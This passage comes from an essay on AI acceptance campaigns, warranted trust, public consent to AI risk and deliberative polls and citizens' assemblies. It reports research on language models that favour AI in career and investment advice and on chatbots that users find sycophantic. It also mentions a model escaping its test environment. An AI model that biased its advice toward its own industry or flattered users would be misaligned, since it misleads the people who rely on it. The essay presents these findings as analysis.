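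Funding raises the same issue on both sides. The Inquirer reports that a fellowship required online creators to devote 60 percent of their output over eight weeks to AI's impact on society. ControlAI, a British group that warns about superintelligence, paid for a YouTube collaboration that drew 1.6 million views. All the videos on its own channel had drawn just over 8,000 views in about two years. Viewers came for a creator they already trusted, so they needed to know who was paying. Hank Green, whose science channel made a video sponsored by ControlAI, says he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone.

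### Warranted trust

Trust is warranted when it rises and falls with the trustworthiness of the person or system being trusted. A campaign that raises trust in AI companies does not make that trust warranted, because a careless company could run the same campaign with the same result.

Suppose a hospital is choosing among 100 AI systems, of which 80 deserve trust and 20 don't. The odds that a randomly chosen system deserves trust are 4 to 1. A new piece of evidence should change those odds as follows:

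new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the system deserves trust ÷ chance of it if the system doesn't)

If every maker runs a reassuring film, the fraction is 1 ÷ 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1, so the hospital has learned nothing from the film, even if it feels reassured. If independent testers pass 90 percent of the systems that deserve trust and 10 percent of those that don't, the fraction for a system that passes is 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. The odds then rise to 36 to 1, which means that about 97 percent of the systems that pass deserve trust.

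A patient who trusts a good system because of the film is right only by luck, since she would have trusted a bad one just as much. If an update made the system worse next year, she would have no reason to become more careful, because the film would be as reassuring as before. Showing her the film also fails to respect her ability to judge for herself, because it makes her confident without giving her anything she could use to check that confidence or to advise a friend whose hospital uses a different system.

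Warnings can fail in the same way. A message that makes people distrust all AI developers equally doesn't help them tell a careful company from a reckless one, and it gives companies less reason to be careful. By this standard, openness can succeed even when it lowers trust, because people who trust a company less after learning that it delayed reporting an accident now trust it more accurately.

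### Speakers with something to gain

A conflict of interest gives a speaker a reason to say something whether or not it is true. AI executives have an obvious conflict when they promise large benefits. Warnings of extinction may also serve them, as Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, because a product that could destroy the world must be powerful. Anthropic has advertised with "hard questions" about AI, in a commercial that Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, took as a hint that the technology could be deadly.

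People normally give extra weight to an admission that hurts the speaker. A warning about AI loses that extra weight if it helps to sell AI. In its statement *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the digital rights group Fight for the Future says that the public can't really trust anything "these self-interested billionaires say" but should believe them that AI is dangerous. This position is consistent only if there is evidence of the danger that doesn't depend on the billionaires' word, such as tests by outside researchers.

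Disclosure helps, though less than one might expect. In 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore reported an experiment in which people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the guessers did not discount their advice enough. An AI company that labels its advertisements properly meets a minimum standard, but viewers may still end up with too favourable a view.

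AI systems that talk to users about AI create a newer conflict. For *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked language models for advice on investments, studies, careers and startups. AI appeared in most of the recommendation lists, usually in first place. When the researchers changed only a job's title to one related to AI, the models' salary estimates rose by about 10 percent. A student who asks a chatbot what to study could therefore get advice that favours the chatbot's own industry, and she could not detect the bias from a single answer.

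The models may have picked up enthusiasm for AI from their training text without anyone intending it. But a company that knows about this bias and leaves it in place because it is good for business is responsible for it, and Klenk's account would count that as manipulation.

Users may not be suspicious enough to protect themselves. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot, with another person or with nobody. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also as more sycophantic. Some of that trust may be warranted, since the chatbots gave more facts and explained their recommendations more often. Despite the higher trust in chatbots, donations did not differ between the groups.

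A chatbot's maker has an even more direct interest when the conversation is about rules for chatbots. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a benchmark for judging how language models influence users' views, includes such proposals, for example that chatbots should cite only peer-reviewed science and major news outlets. A company could ask independent researchers to compare its model's answers on AI regulation with its answers on regulating medicines or aircraft, and publish the results. If the model consistently gave more arguments against regulating AI than against regulating the others, users would know to seek advice on AI regulation elsewhere.

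## Public consent, and whether a campaign can produce it

A company could tell the complete truth about advanced AI and still wrong people by exposing them to a danger they never agreed to. Skiers choose to risk a broken leg, but if an AI system helps someone release a virus, most of the people who die will have had no part in building the system or deciding that it was worth the risk.

### Why imposing a risk needs a justification

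Risk analysts usually multiply each possible harm by its probability, add up the results and compare the total with the benefits. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) argues that this method leaves out who bears the risk. He imagines a gas leak in a factory. The only available repairman could fix it but would have a 90 percent chance of dying. The manager could instead release the gas, giving each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1 percent chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if the manager releases the gas. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send the repairman, because it would be unfair to put so much of the risk on one person.

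Hansson starts from a presumption that people have a right not to have others put their health or property at risk. The right can't be absolute, since anyone who drives through a town slightly endangers everyone in it. To find out when the right gives way, he considers a series of rules, each meant to fix a fault in the one before:

1. **The total benefit outweighs the risk.** This lets a factory endanger its neighbours to enrich people elsewhere.
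2. **The benefit to the person at risk outweighs it.** This would ban nearly all traffic, because most other people's driving does nothing for her.
3. **People may also exchange the same risk.** She accepts the danger from other drivers because they accept the danger from her. But this doesn't cover people who exchange different risks, such as living near different factories.
4. **The risk belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.** She puts up with one factory's pollution, and people elsewhere put up with pollution from the factory that makes what she buys. But the rule also permits a society in which the poor do all the dangerous work and are barely better off than they would be alone.
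5. **The system is also equitable.** She must get a fair share of the advantages.

Hansson offers the last rule as a preliminary answer. Whether advanced AI could meet it depends on how widely people share the benefits. A farmer in Malawi who has never used a chatbot would face much the same danger from an engineered pandemic as an investor in San Francisco, who has far more to gain if AI succeeds. *The perpetual technological cage* makes this argument about superintelligence and predicts that without a global consensus, everyone will share the risks but not the benefits. That prediction could be wrong, because cheap new medicines might reach Malawi too.

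The rule leaves a lot open, including how large a fair share is. Steigleder complains in *Risk and Rights* that attempts to work out which risks are compatible with people's rights are still only sketches. The rule also doesn't require anyone's agreement, so a well-meaning dictator could satisfy it. But people will disagree about whether a system is fair and works to their advantage, and consent is one way to decide whose judgement counts.

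A campaign can easily overlook the question of whether anyone is entitled to impose a risk on the public. Hansson observes that supporters of nuclear energy emphasise how small the risks are, while opponents question whether it is right to risk a calamity at all. An advertisement that puts the chance of an AI disaster at one in a million may reassure people about the size of the risk without explaining what entitles a company to take that chance with their lives.

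### Individual, hypothetical and democratic consent

Individual consent works well when a risk falls on one person who can refuse it. A patient can decline an AI diagnosis, and an adult can decide whether to take a chatbot's advice about her savings. But nobody can opt out of a shared risk such as a pandemic. If building a powerful model required everyone's agreement, any one of eight billion people could stop it. Hansson points out that the same rule would let anyone veto a neighbour's car or coal fire, producing "a society of stalemates".

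Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to if they were reasonable and well informed. Doctors rely on something similar when they treat an unconscious patient. It is hard to apply to advanced AI because reasonable people follow different rules about risk. Suppose a new system has a 99 percent chance of giving everyone ten more years of life and a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, with an average loss of 40 years each. The expected gain is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 40, or 9.5 years. Someone who maximises expected years would accept, while someone who wants above all to avoid the worst outcome would refuse. Hansson concludes that nobody has shown that people with such different rules would reach a consensus. A company that claims hypothetical consent has probably assumed that everyone shares its own attitude to risk.

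Democratic authorization is the most realistic option for advanced AI. A legislature or a referendum can permit a risk on behalf of a whole country, including those who voted against it. Those voters have reason to accept the result because they had an equal vote and can try to reverse the decision later. But reversal may be impossible if a company has released a dangerous model that anyone can copy, and it is certainly impossible after extinction. Many countries require a supermajority to change their constitutions, and the case for requiring one to permit this risk is at least as good.

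Polls and sales figures do not amount to public authorization. More than a billion people use AI, but asking a chatbot to draft a letter does not mean consenting to the building of systems that surpass human intelligence.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence makes public approval a formal condition for developing superintelligence. According to Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, its signers want development banned until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep control of it, and until it has "strong public buy-in". Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

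Scientists might agree that superintelligence is controllable while the public still rejects it for fear of losing their livelihoods. Public enthusiasm, however strong, wouldn't show that it is controllable. Even a completely successful acceptance campaign would therefore meet only one of the two conditions, and if it took money from risk work, it could delay the scientific consensus that the other requires.

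The Statement does not define "strong public buy-in". It could mean 55 percent support in one American poll or two thirds in a worldwide vote, and it could mean enthusiasm or tolerance. In its announcement, the institute also criticizes companies for lacking "broad public consent". Consent is a more demanding standard than buy-in, since people can buy into a decision someone else has already made.

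The wording of a poll could matter a great deal. Since September 2026, US agencies have had to call all AI "super intelligence". A pollster who used the term that way might record approval of spam filters and chatbots as approval of the technology the signers want to ban.

On most measures, buy-in is a long way off. A comment on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) cites a poll in which 64 percent opposed developing superhuman AI before it was proved safe, and only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. Polls like the five in Hendrix's *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (2026) don't measure buy-in directly, because some people who say AI is moving too fast might support superintelligence if developers went more slowly.

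### What manufactured approval is worth

A developer who needs public approval can either build something that deserves it or use messaging to make the public more accepting. Critics of such messaging argue that it defeats the purpose of requiring approval.

If people who would bear a risk have a right to accept or refuse it, their approval matters partly because it expresses their own judgement. A surgeon who hides an operation's death rate may get a signed consent form, but the surgeon has made the decision for the patient. A company that wins public approval by manipulation does the same to the public. But someone who changes her mind after hearing an honest argument is still deciding for herself.

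The other reason is that people's approval is some evidence of whether a system is acceptable, and a campaign that raises approval of good and bad systems alike weakens that evidence.

A campaign can make public approval weaker evidence that an AI system is acceptable. Suppose that 100 of 200 AI systems are acceptable. Without a campaign, the public approves 70 percent of the acceptable systems and 30 percent of the unacceptable ones. Of the 100 systems approved, 70 are acceptable, so approval raises the chance that a system is acceptable from 50 to 70 percent. If a campaign lifts the approval rates to 90 and 80 percent, the public approves 170 systems, of which 90 are acceptable, and approval raises the chance only to about 53 percent.

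The effect depends on the kind of campaign, as the table shows. The figures are all invented.

| | Acceptable systems approved | Unacceptable systems approved | Chance that an approved system is acceptable | Chance that a rejected system is acceptable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No campaign | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 70% | 30% |
| Campaign that promotes every system | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 53% | 33% |
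| Campaign that helps people tell them apart | 90 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 82% | 11% |
| Campaign that warns against every system | 20 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 67% | 47% |

Indiscriminate promotion makes public approval a poor guide to whether a system is acceptable, and indiscriminate alarm makes rejection a poor guide too. After the warning campaign, nearly half of the rejected systems are acceptable, so rejection is very weak evidence that a system is unacceptable. A campaign that helps people judge each system makes both approval and rejection more informative, even though it also raises approval of acceptable systems.

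Real campaigns rarely change opinion nearly this much, so they also spoil less evidence. The public may also be a worse judge than in the example. People can't tell from an advertisement or a chat window whether a model would help someone build a weapon. They are better placed to say whether they want the benefits and are willing to run the risk. Hansson adds that non-experts have to allow for the chance that the experts are wrong, which can be a large part of the risk as they see it.

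### The democratic case for persuasion

Advocacy is an ordinary part of democracy, and consent doesn't become invalid because somebody argued for it. In Gallup's polls, American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 percent in 1996 to about 70 percent in the early 2020s, after decades of campaigning. Hardly anyone thinks the campaigning made the later figure a less genuine expression of what Americans believed. A rule that only unprompted opinions count would also favour whatever people thought first.

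Political leaders may try to change minds too. A senator who thinks that voters are wrong about AI can ignore them, follow them or argue with them. Arguing with voters shows them more respect than ignoring them, and they can still vote her out. AI companies know things about their products that nobody else does, so a rule that kept them silent would leave voters less informed and leave the debate to the companies' opponents, who also campaign.

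Refusing a technology can also harm people. After a 1998 paper wrongly linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, the share of young children in England who received it fell from about 92 to about 80 percent, and measles later became established in Britain again. Most of the children who caught it had no say in whether they were vaccinated. If people reject an AI system that finds tumours because they have confused it with something more dangerous, some patients will die who would have lived, even though no one imposed a risk on them.

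This is a strong case for letting companies argue, and for doctors and regulators to correct false fears. It is a weaker defence of messages designed to win approval by whatever works. Parents could ask about the vaccine's long safety record, but superintelligence has no such record. A refusal is also easier to reverse than a release. A country that bans a system this year can allow it next year, although that doesn't help patients who die in the meantime.

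### Unequal money and government persuasion

Persuasion is easier to defend when both sides can afford it. AI companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on television advertising, while people who object to a data centre may have a few thousand for leaflets. But in the 2026 elections, super PACs concerned with AI safety spent more than those backed by the industry, with much of the money coming from Anthropic. People who had grown rich from AI therefore paid for a large part of both the promotion and the warnings in those elections. Someone without that money, such as a nurse who worries about AI in her hospital, has no comparable way to be heard.

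Britain limits campaign spending in referendums. In the 2016 vote on leaving the European Union, the official campaign on each side could spend up to £7 million and claim up to £600,000 of public money. A similar rule for a vote on AI would stop either side from drowning out the other, but it could not make their arguments equally honest.

Shortly before those official campaigns began, the British government spent about £9.3 million on sending every household a leaflet that argued for staying in the European Union. That was more than either official campaign was allowed to spend. The government lost the vote, so public money doesn't guarantee success. But voters who wanted to leave had still helped to pay for a leaflet that opposed their view.

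Government persuasion raises a further problem, because voters are supposed to authorize what the government does. If officials use public money to produce that authorization, they are partly authorizing themselves. US law bars federal agencies from using their funds for "publicity or propaganda" that Congress has not authorized. In 2015, Congress's auditors found that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken this rule by getting supporters to share a message about a water regulation without telling readers that the agency had written it.

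Governments still have to inform the public. A regulator that publishes its test results for a medical AI system, including the bad ones, helps patients decide. A ministry that pays for a film about how AI will make the nation great is seeking the public's approval, and it should at least disclose that it funded the film.

### People outside the countries that decide

A referendum in the United States would give a say to only about 4 percent of the world's population. Even if a campaign persuaded every American to accept superintelligence, Americans could not consent for Brazilians or Nigerians, who would also die if it went badly wrong. Patel and Wilson (2025) complained in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that the public had very few voices in the debate at that year's AI summit in Paris.

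Future generations cannot consent to decisions made today, so someone has to represent their interests. Ekeli describes an argument that people today can be responsible for damage to resources their descendants will need, because it is fairly safe to assume that future people will need food, water and air.

Governments may also feel that they can't wait for anyone's consent. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, compare the race between AI companies, and between the United States and China, to a hunt in which a group can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Each hunter would rather share the stag, but will chase a hare if he expects the others to leave. The stag represents a slower, safer pace and the hare a temporary lead. They argue that each racer needs checks that the others are keeping to the agreed pace, and that there must be a witness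 they all believe. Evaluators hired by the companies can't reassure a rival government, so Landemore and Tang propose a global citizens' assembly that is independent of companies and governments.

Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to trust such an assembly. Its members would also have to rely on technical evaluators to detect cheating. But they could say something about what risks people around the world are willing to run, which neither government can credibly do alone.

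### How a deliberative poll works

A deliberative poll differs from a campaign because its organizers don't decide beforehand which answer counts as success. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method, and his laboratory at Stanford University has used it several times for AI. It usually goes like this:

1. The organizers recruit a random sample of the public and ask the participants what they think.
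2. Advisers with different views check a briefing document for accuracy and balance, and the participants read it.
3. The participants discuss the proposals in small groups. At a forum on generative AI that Meta commissioned, groups of about 8 to 12 people met online in sessions of about three hours, according to Democracy Technologies.
4. Each group suggests questions for experts, who answer in front of everyone. Meta's forum had a panel of six, and the groups voted on what to ask them.
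5. The participants answer the original questionnaire again.
6. The organizers compare the changes with those in a control group, which answers both questionnaires but doesn't take part in the discussions.

The control group is important because opinion can change for reasons other than the deliberation. If support for a proposal rises from 40 to 52 percent among the participants and from 40 to 43 percent in the control group, the estimated effect of the deliberation is 9 percentage points, not 12.

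Deliberative polls also suggest a test for campaigns. *DeliberationBench* uses them to judge how chatbots influence people. As Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* explains, a chatbot should affect users' views in much the same way as a deliberative poll on the same topic would. If deliberation raises approval of AI diagnosis by 5 points and an advertising campaign raises it by 20, the campaign has probably oversold the technology. A match would be reassuring but not conclusive, since a misleading advertisement could shift opinion by the same amount.

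### What people say about AI after deliberating

Meta's 2023 forum had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 1,108 people in its control groups. Afterwards, a majority in each country thought AI had had a positive impact. Participants also accepted chatbots that seem human, as long as users know they are talking to AI.

In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on AI systems that help decide matters such as who gets a job or a home. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports control groups of 273 and 67 people, respectively. The Colorado sample is too small for precise conclusions, because a result of 50 percent among 52 people could be off by about 14 points in either direction by chance.

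A month later, 503 people in India and the United States discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, they became more open to riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. A company that wants acceptance may therefore gain more from adding an approval step than from advertising.

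A Norwegian experiment provides better evidence that deliberation can raise support. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues asked people to discuss specific public uses of AI, including decisions about where to settle refugees and whether to grant prisoners parole. According to a summary in Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, participants became more supportive overall after learning about these uses, as the deficit model predicts. But the people who studied GM crops for Britain's "GM Nation?" debate became more worried about the risks, so deliberation doesn't reliably push opinion in one direction, which makes its results much more informative for decision-makers.

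A cheaper method leaves out the discussion. The Program for Public Consultation (2024) briefs people on a proposal, shows them strong arguments for and against it, and then asks for their recommendation. Experts on each side review the text beforehand. In a later survey of this kind by the University of Maryland, 79 percent, including majorities of Republicans and Democrats, wanted AI programs that make decisions to pass a government test before anyone could use them, compared with 81 percent in 2024. Most people therefore seem to support regulation even after seeing the main arguments against it, including that companies can deal with risks faster than governments.

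### Citizens' assemblies and their influence

A citizens' assembly also brings together randomly chosen people, but they usually meet for longer and write joint recommendations. In early 2024, the Belgian government invited 60 residents to spend three weekends discussing AI in Europe. European negotiators had already agreed on the AI Act, the EU's main law on the subject, in December 2023, so the panel came too late to influence it.

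Canadian assemblies on online expression had better timing. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, lists the assemblies' recommendations, which included a regulator for digital services, an ombudsperson and transparency about decisions made by algorithms. A 2024 government bill proposed a regulator and an ombudsperson for online safety, but it lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

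Taiwan may offer the clearest example of a deliberative poll influencing law. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* includes a March 2024 poll in Taiwan on using AI to protect the integrity of information. The roughly 450 people who took part online supported making platforms more responsible for fraudulent advertisements. That July, Taiwan passed a law requiring large platforms to disclose who pays for advertisements. The government was already under pressure to act against online fraud, so the law might have passed without the poll.

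*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to helping to judge how much risk a society should bear, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted properly. It would leave risk assessment to specialists. It also argues that assemblies are badly suited to finding out why a model escaped its test environment, because that requires experts who can work fast and handle dangerous information. An assembly could, however, agree in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, such as whether they may shut down a model that hospitals rely on.

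### Cost, framing and results that nobody must follow

Deliberation is expensive per participant. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate cost more than €5 million for 150 members, or over €33,000 each. The total is less than Build American AI planned to spend on advertising in a few months, so cost alone is a poor reason for an industry with such budgets to avoid deliberation. But the cost per person is a serious obstacle to involving a whole country. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* discusses an old proposal for a national "Deliberation Day" before elections, which would probably need legislation. It also suggests that automated moderators could make large online discussions more practical.

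AI can also summarise what people say. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* describes an experiment in which participants preferred an AI mediator's summaries of their discussions to human-written ones. But if an AI company's model moderates a debate about that company's products, people have good reason to worry about bias, even if nobody intends it. Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern deliberation that relies on AI.

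Organizers can also shape the result through their choice of questions. Meta co-sponsored the forum on AI agents with Cohere, Microsoft and other companies. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), the guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Someone who thought companies should not build more capable agents had little to vote for. Fishkin said that the forum was "building trust", but if the sponsors measured its success that way, it would become a more polite form of acceptance messaging. Sponsors would find it harder to use a forum this way if critics helped write the questions and participants always had the option of saying no.

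Most of these exercises don't bind anyone. In its account of the forum, Meta calls public consultation important but doesn't commit to following the results. Landemore gives other examples in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. In 2023, Anthropic and a nonprofit asked about 1,000 Americans for principles to guide a chatbot, and a test model trained on them was less biased in some areas. But in January 2026, Anthropic published new principles for Claude that a small internal team had written with advice from outside experts. OpenAI paid ten teams to develop ways of gathering public input, but Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never came close to the scale that the company's reach could support.

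Landemore's own plan starts with a worldwide consultation through chatbots, then moves to live online discussions, citizens' assemblies in every country, and finally a global assembly. She admits that the first stage would have limited legitimacy, because AI users don't represent humanity and the models may flatten cultural differences. The result would not be legally binding, but she hopes it would gain influence over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did. By then, a company that expects to build superintelligence within a few years could already have done so.

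Governments can ignore assemblies as well. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the French convention's proposals "without filter", but in early 2021 its members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average. Ireland has a better record, partly because it put some recommendations to a national vote. In 2017, 64 percent of the members of an Irish citizens' assembly recommended allowing abortion for any reason, and the following year 66 percent of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban.

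But in March 2024, Irish voters rejected two constitutional changes on family and care, with about 68 and 74 percent voting no, after another assembly had recommended reforms in those areas. The government had altered the assembly's wording, which may explain part of the defeat. Still, the results show why a small group's considered approval can't replace everyone else's consent. An assembly on superintelligence could decide what to put to voters and explain its reasons, and voters could then accept or reject the proposal. Their agreement would mean more because they could have refused, as with the Swedish and Finnish towns that could veto a nuclear waste site.
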